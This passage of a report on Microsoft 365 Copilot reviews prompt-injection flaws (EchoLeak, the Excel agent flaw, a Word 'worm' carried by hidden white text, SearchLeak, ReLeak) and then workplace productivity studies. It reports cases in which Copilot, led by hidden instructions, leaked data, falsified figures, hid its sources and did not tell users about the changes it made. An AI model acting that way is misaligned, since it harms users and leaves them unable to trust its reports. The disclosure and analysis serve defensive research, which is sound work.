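- A filter looked for prompt injection in incoming text. The email read like instructions to an employee, so the filter let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites, but it failed to recognise some of the ways to write a link.
- The Copilot page could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request elsewhere.
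- Copilot normally refers to the sources it has used. The email persuaded it not to mention the email.

Of these flaws, the failure to block malicious instructions in emails is the hardest to fix. Microsoft can add link formats to a list, but business emails often contain legitimate instructions, and a filter that blocked all instructions would make Copilot useless for email.

Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any emails, Teams messages or files it had retrieved. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

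Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix EchoLeak there without customers installing anything. Ravia describes the flaws in detail but not how Microsoft fixed them. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in that it worked on a commercial product, but the only known attacks were by researchers.

### The Excel flaw of March 2026

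On 10 March 2026, a day after declaring the editing features generally available in Excel and Word, Microsoft disclosed an Excel flaw involving those features. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public vulnerability database, gives Microsoft's rating as critical, with a score of 7.5. According to the advisory, an attacker could make "Copilot Agent mode", now called edit mode, send data out over a network connection it was not supposed to make.

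Microsoft classified the flaw as cross-site scripting, a common web bug in which a program builds a page from someone else's text without neutralising any code in it, so the page runs that code. ZDI's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) calls the flaw a simple bug made much more interesting because an attacker could use it to make the Copilot agent leak data. ZDI, which buys and reports software flaws, expects to see this kind of attack more often.

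The advisory does not list the data at risk, which probably included the open workbook. Copilot in Excel also began using Work IQ that month, so some users' emails and other files may have been accessible too.

Sources also disagree on whether the victim had to do anything. Microsoft called the attack zero-click and scored it as requiring no user action. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it a lower score, 4.7, because it assumes that the user has to act and that less data would leak (GCVE, 2026). Microsoft's advisory rules out an attack through the preview pane, so the victim probably had to open the workbook, in which case "zero-click" meant that no further click was necessary.

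Microsoft knew of no exploitation and considered it unlikely. In late October, an automated forecast in the same database put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 1.3%. The attack has no public account as detailed as Ravia's, perhaps because Microsoft may have found the flaw itself. The first advisory credits an anonymous finder, but STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) credits the Microsoft Office Security Team.

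Customers had to install this fix, a security update for the Windows version of Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise. Action1's *CVE-2026-26144* recommended that organisations unable to update immediately restrict outbound traffic from Office programs and disable or limit Agent Mode.

Cross-site scripting and prompt injection both make a system treat data as instructions. The well-established remedy for cross-site scripting is to convert special characters in the text so that the browser displays the text instead of running it as code. No similar conversion makes a sentence harmless to a model while keeping it readable.

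### Hidden instructions that spread through Word

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) disclosed the flaw most relevant to edit mode on 28 July 2026, more than four months after Microsoft declared the editing features generally available in Word. It showed that instructions hidden in white text in one Word document could make Copilot falsify another. In the demonstration by Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, Copilot halved every financial figure in a draft quarterly report. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), Copilot also copied the hidden instructions into the finished report, still in white text, and did not tell the user about either change.

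The report could then infect the next document. If a colleague used it as source material, the instructions could take effect again, even if the original file no longer existed. The user might attach the infected file, or Copilot might find it through Work IQ.

News reports called this a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It is slower than the name suggests because every new copy requires somebody to draft or edit with Copilot (Constantin, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, 2026). Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) adds that opening the file was not enough in the demonstration and that there is no public evidence of attacks on real organisations.

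Microsoft tried twice to stop it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the flaw |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed it |
| 3 April | Microsoft released a new version of Edit with Copilot, which blocked the original wording |
| 9 April | Måløy succeeded with different wording |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | Måløy succeeded again, with the even newer GPT-5.6 |
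| 28 July | Måløy published the findings, without the wording of the attack |

Microsoft said that it had "addressed the findings" and that it blocks malicious instructions at several points. Måløy wrote that the attack still worked with all of Microsoft's measures in place. Both statements could be true if Microsoft was referring only to the prompts it received. Måløy's test is better evidence for users because it included new wording, as a real attacker would. But the test is months old, and Copilot has received newer models since.

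Måløy advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted and to review them before giving them to Copilot. An ordinary read-through won't reveal white text, though, so the reader would have to look for it, for example by changing the colour of all the text. Checking the finished report against the original figures is more reliable. Track Changes should help when Copilot edits an existing report, but a new draft has no earlier version to compare it with.

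### Data leaks disclosed since general availability

In June 2026 Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. It could expose emails, calendar details and files after one click on a link, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so checking where it went would not have protected anyone. The attack combined prompt injection with two conventional bugs, one of them in Bing, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft has mitigated the flaw.

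The team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes them as zero-click ways to steal data. Each starts with an email that the victim doesn't need to open, and takes effect when Copilot retrieves that email for an ordinary request. The data can then leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaws behind all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real victims.

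In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) reports that Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a negative conclusion. Still, the new attacks closely resemble EchoLeak. More than a year after Microsoft fixed that flaw, an unread email could again make Copilot leak data through an image.

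Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a set of flaws, since patched, and a method that combines data theft with persistence. Such an attack can continue after the conversation in which it began.

### What permissions, labels and network limits can do

Copilot works with the permissions of the person who uses it. If a warehouse manager can't open the payroll folder, an attacker who tricks the manager's Copilot can't get the payroll from it either. A company can therefore reduce the damage from an attack by removing access that people don't need. But permissions don't distinguish the manager's own request from an instruction in a stranger's email, since Copilot carries out both with the manager's access. Ravia compares this to a program that gets a more privileged one to fetch protected data for it.

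Ravia also writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Stricter permissions could still have reduced the amount of data exposed to the attack.

A sensitivity label marks a file as, for example, "Confidential", and can encrypt it or restrict what people may do with it. Administrators can also use labels to keep Copilot from processing certain files, which prevents it from leaking their contents. This works only if somebody has labelled the files correctly. If the rules allow Copilot to read a confidential file, an attacker may be able to use its contents through a malicious instruction. Labels on a company's own files also don't remove hidden text from a supplier's quote.

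Network limits are meant to stop data from leaving even if an attacker has tricked the model, but they can fail. EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, and one of the ReLeak attacks got past a documented block on outbound traffic. A company's own firewall may not help much either, because Copilot needs to communicate with Microsoft's servers.

None of these three protections would have reliably stopped Copilot from halving the figures in Måløy's report. The user had permission to edit the document, and no data had to leave the company.

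Filters can catch some such attacks, but a model has to read a text to decide whether it is hostile. As Måløy puts it, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A separate filter with no tools is safer than relying on the main model, because an attacker who fools the filter can't make it edit or send anything. But the filter can still let a malicious email through, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

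A stronger approach is to limit what Copilot can do after it has read something untrusted, just as the planning agent in the plan mode prototype had no editing tools. Microsoft could, for example, make data theft harder by cutting off web access while an outside file is in Copilot's context, or make falsification easier to notice by requiring the user to confirm every change to an existing figure. Users would face more interruptions, and Copilot could no longer search the web partway through a job that involves a supplier's file.

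## Use and productivity in workplaces

Companies need to know whether Copilot saves more time than it takes to check its work. Microsoft has published figures on how often people use the new editing features and how much they like them, but none on time saved. The workplace studies that measured time appear to have tested older versions of Copilot.

### Microsoft's figures from April 2026

When Microsoft announced general availability on 22 April 2026, it gave these changes over the previous month:

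| App | Tries per user per week | New-user retention | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | +52% | +11% | +21% |
| Excel | +67% | +50% | +65% |
| PowerPoint | +11% | +36% | +25% |

Microsoft did not publish the starting values, the number of users or ratings, or results for a comparison group that kept the old version.

Without the starting values, it is impossible to tell how satisfied anyone is. The figures are most likely relative increases, so the thumbs-up rate in Excel became 1.65 times as high as before. Both of these invented examples fit:

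| Invented example | Before | After | Ratings that are still thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad product gets better | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| A mediocre product gets good | 50% | 82.5% | 17.5% |

The new rate is 65% higher than the old one and can't exceed 100%, so the old rate was at most about 61% (100 ÷ 1.65). If Microsoft calculates the rate as a share of all ratings, at least 39% of the ratings in Excel used to be thumbs-down.

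A rise in tries is also ambiguous. Suppose an accountant used to make three requests a week in Excel and now makes five, an increase of 67%. The accountant may have found two more jobs for Copilot, or two of the original three jobs may now take a second attempt. In *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*, Maruccia asked what "engagement" in a word processor means. The question is fair, since most people open Word to finish a document and then close it.

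Tries, satisfaction and retention all rose in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which is decent evidence that users preferred the new version to the old one. If most of the extra tries had been retries, satisfaction and retention would probably have fallen.

It is less clear how much of the change came from the editing features. Copilot in Excel also began to use Work IQ in March, and some people will have tried the new version only because it was the default. The mix of users may have changed too, because unlicensed staff at large organisations lost Copilot in the apps on 15 April. If the figures included these people and they rarely used Copilot, the average number of tries would have risen when they lost access, even if nobody else used it more.

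### Paid licences and actual use

The number of paid Copilot licences, which Microsoft calls seats, has grown quickly. Microsoft gave its first official count, 15 million, in January, when it had 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The count excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat without a paid Copilot licence. It reached 20 million in April and passed 30 million in July (Law, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*), or about one seat for every 15 of January's subscribers. Microsoft gave no new number in October.

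The list price is $30 per user per month, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that many customers pay 20 to 40% less, or $18 to $24.

A paid Copilot licence may go unused, or be used only to summarise meetings. The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that about 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in 30 days. The share peaked at 71% in Teams, but never exceeded 23% in Excel or 24% in PowerPoint.

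The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating ministries, found in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) that about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on a typical working day. Licence holders averaged 72 actions each over 63 working days, or just over one a day. In Excel and PowerPoint, daily use peaked at 7% of licence holders.

Copilot could do much less in Excel and PowerPoint then, so these shares are probably higher now. Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year, according to Microsoft figures that Millward (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Paid seats only doubled between January and July, so a larger share of licence holders probably use Copilot every day. But Microsoft did not say how many of them edit files with it.

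Millward also reported that 90% of Copilot queries used Auto, so users picked a specific model, such as Claude or GPT, for at most one query in ten. Because Auto is the default, this doesn't show that users prefer it.

Companies that use audit logs to measure their own use could also mistake opening documents for using Copilot. The logs include events that nobody requested, such as the summary Word generates automatically for a document, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026).

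### Time savings that workers report

The best-known figure comes from the UK government's trial, in which users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service asked them to pick a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, then used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Over a year, 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 working days.

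Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than those who didn't. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a given month, according to usage data. If everyone who didn't answer had saved no time, the average saving would have been about 9 minutes. The true figure is probably between that and the survey average, assuming that people can estimate how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

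The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025, before edit mode was released.

The 19 minutes seems to be an average across eight routine tasks. It can hardly be a total, because DWP reports savings of 26 minutes for searching and 25 minutes for writing emails. If so, somebody who did all eight tasks would save about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. DWP gave out licences first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues, and acknowledges that its adjustments may not have removed all the differences between the two groups.

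HMRC, the UK's tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random in a later phase of its own trials. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants reported saving about 60 minutes a week, after HMRC corrected for uneven use and for bias in who answered. That is about 12 minutes per working day, less than half the figure from the government-wide trial. Although it still relies on users' own estimates, it is the most believable of these figures because HMRC corrected for the most obvious distortion.

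The Department for Business and Trade made a different correction. Its staff kept a diary for a week in November 2024 and recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. If a task took one hour instead of an estimated three, it counted as two hours saved. If the person didn't use the result, or did the task only because Copilot was available, it counted as one hour lost. The correction made a large difference:

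| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction is a little too strict, since an analysis that nobody would have done without Copilot may still be valuable. But it accounts for the time people spend on output they throw away, which most surveys leave out. The sample was small and self-selected. The department had 1,000 licences and received 300 usable diaries, 82% of them from people who had volunteered for the pilot.

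### Time that Microsoft measured

The largest randomised experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Copilot for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long everyone spent in email, meetings and Word, so the data don't depend on workers' memories.

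The clearest effect was on email, which took people an average of 11.7 hours a week before the experiment. Those with a licence spent an average of 1.3 hours less, including people who never used Copilot. The researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours for people who became regular users because they had a licence, counting as regular anyone who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. These users replied to about as many conversations as before. In a revised version, Dillon and colleagues give a saving of two hours for a broader group, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment.

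A saving of 1.3 hours a week is about 16 minutes a day, so the 12 minutes that HMRC's staff reported is entirely plausible. For the files that edit mode works on, the evidence is much weaker:

- Regular Word users spent about as long in Word as before and finished about as many documents.
- They completed documents written with colleagues sooner. These normally took 12 days, and people with a licence finished them almost two days earlier on average.
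- They finished documents they wrote alone no faster.
- The researchers did not analyse Excel and PowerPoint, where few people used Copilot at the time.

The days in the second point are calendar days between creating and completing the document. Finishing two days earlier could mean a few hours' less work, or only a shorter wait for someone to deal with a colleague's comments.

Three of the four researchers named on the paper work at Microsoft, and the company's marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment and automatic measurement leave less room for bias than a survey does, and the paper reports several disappointing results. But the firms were atypical. All were interested in adopting Copilot early, but most kept their highest-priority workers out of the experiment because only half the participants would get a licence, according to a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365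 Copilot* (2025).

Usage also varied widely between firms, from 6.3% of workers' weeks at the lowest-usage firm to 75% at the highest. A worker's employer predicted usage better than the worker's industry or previous habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that differences in training and management explain this, but they couldn't observe those differences. A company that buys Copilot may therefore not get the same result as another company that did.

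### The quality of the work

In Microsoft's experiment, the researchers never saw the content of anyone's work, so they could not tell whether people had saved time by doing tasks badly. To assess quality, the Department for Business and Trade watched six people with Copilot and five without do short tasks, and an analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Quality with | Quality without |
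|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

People using Copilot summarised reports better and in less than a third of the time. They made slides much faster, but the slides were worse and full of mistakes. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate.

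The test had only 11 participants, so one unusually skilled person could have changed any of these results, and the department treats them as supplementary. The test also used Copilot as it was around the end of 2024, before it could edit a workbook step by step, so the results don't show how well edit mode works.

The comparison with the diaries may stay relevant longer than the scores. Staff said they were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of the data analysis tasks they recorded, but in the observed tasks, people with Copilot did worse at this kind of work. If that pattern is real, satisfied users can produce bad workbooks without noticing, and Microsoft's 65% rise in thumbs-up ratings for Excel could have come with almost any change in accuracy.

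In DWP's survey, 73% of users said Copilot had improved the quality of their output, but nobody independently compared the work. Many of those users also stressed that Copilot gave them a starting point that still needed human editing.

### Results for the organisation

Time saved with Copilot benefits an employer only if employees use it productively. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they used it for more strategic work, training or, in some cases, lunchtime walks. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement either, but the department asked only six of them.

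Dillon and colleagues also detected no change in the amount or mix of work that people did. One possible reason is that the typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. People can change how they handle their own inbox, but they need their team's agreement to shorten meetings or divide up reports differently. A company that gives Copilot to everybody might see larger effects, but the experiment could not test this.

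*HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported that HMRC was starting with 32,000 licences, rising to 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot projected savings of two million hours a year. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours a year each, close to the 60 minutes a week from the randomised trial.

At the list price, a licence costs $360 a year, so saving 40 hours a year would cost $9 an hour. Almost any office worker's time costs an employer more than that. Copilot can therefore pay for itself even if the real saving is half of what people report, provided that the work is equally good and workers use the saved time productively. There is little evidence for either condition. The Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a separate assessment.

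### No workplace study of edit mode yet

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a workplace study of the agentic editing features. Several papers from 2026 look relevant from their titles but measure something else:

- *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) uses logs from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and estimates that 82 to 89% of that use is for work. The data exclude everything people do with Copilot directly in a document or workbook.
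- *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) asked researchers and administrative staff at two points in time how useful they found Copilot. Both groups were positive, and the researchers' ratings rose significantly. These are opinions about Copilot in general.
- Kumar and colleagues tested plan mode in a laboratory. They write that Microsoft continues to see positive feedback on planning since the release, but give no figures.

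Results from the early trials are a poor guide to how much time edit mode saves. Users no longer have to copy formulas or paragraphs from a chat, so they should save more time than in those trials, but they also have more to check, since one request can alter dozens of cells or slides. If an agent builds a forecast in 8 minutes but an accountant needs an hour to check it, the agent saves little time.

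A company with a few hundred licences could measure how edit mode affects speed and accuracy by giving it to randomly chosen teams first. It could time each job until somebody has checked and approved the file, and have reviewers look for errors without knowing which team made it. Microsoft could do the same on a much larger scale, because it already releases new features to some users before others.

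### What customers like, and what they complain about

In the UK government's Copilot trial, 82% of those surveyed did not want to go back to working without it. Some of the strongest praise came from people with disabilities. At the Department for Business and Trade, a user with ADHD said that Copilot had "levelled the playing field". A user with a hearing disability no longer worried about missing something when taking a sip of water in a meeting. Average time saved doesn't measure benefits like these. Microsoft promoted the government's results as a lesson in using AI on a large scale, but noted that they were self-reported.

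The time it takes to check Copilot's output is among the best-documented complaints. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that staff in an earlier Australian government trial, with nearly 5,765 licences, had to verify and edit the output, which cancelled some of the savings. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their work. At the Department for Business and Trade, checking took longer than usual for 30% of presentations but less time than usual for 51% of emails. An email is short and its author knows what it should say, whereas a single slide can have a wrong number, a missing condition and a broken layout.

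In HMRC's Copilot trial, 46% of non-users mentioned security and data privacy as reasons for not using it. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade confused the paid Copilot with the free Copilot Chat, which has different rules, and some used both less than they could have because they weren't sure what was allowed.

Customers also struggle to tell what they are paying for. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's November announcements and found that only 76 were generally available, most of them for developers and cloud customers. It complained that Microsoft rarely says which licence a new Copilot feature needs, and that several features that sound included cost extra. It advises against counting on a feature until it appears on the screen.

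The default settings can now also affect the bill. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing from 1 December for Copilot Business, the version for organisations with up to 300 seats. Millward reported a default spending limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which resellers can change or set to zero. As of October, the flat fee still covered editing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so the extra charges should come mainly from other services, such as Cowork. A small firm that wants a fixed bill should still check the limit, because the default allows extra spending until someone sets it to zero.
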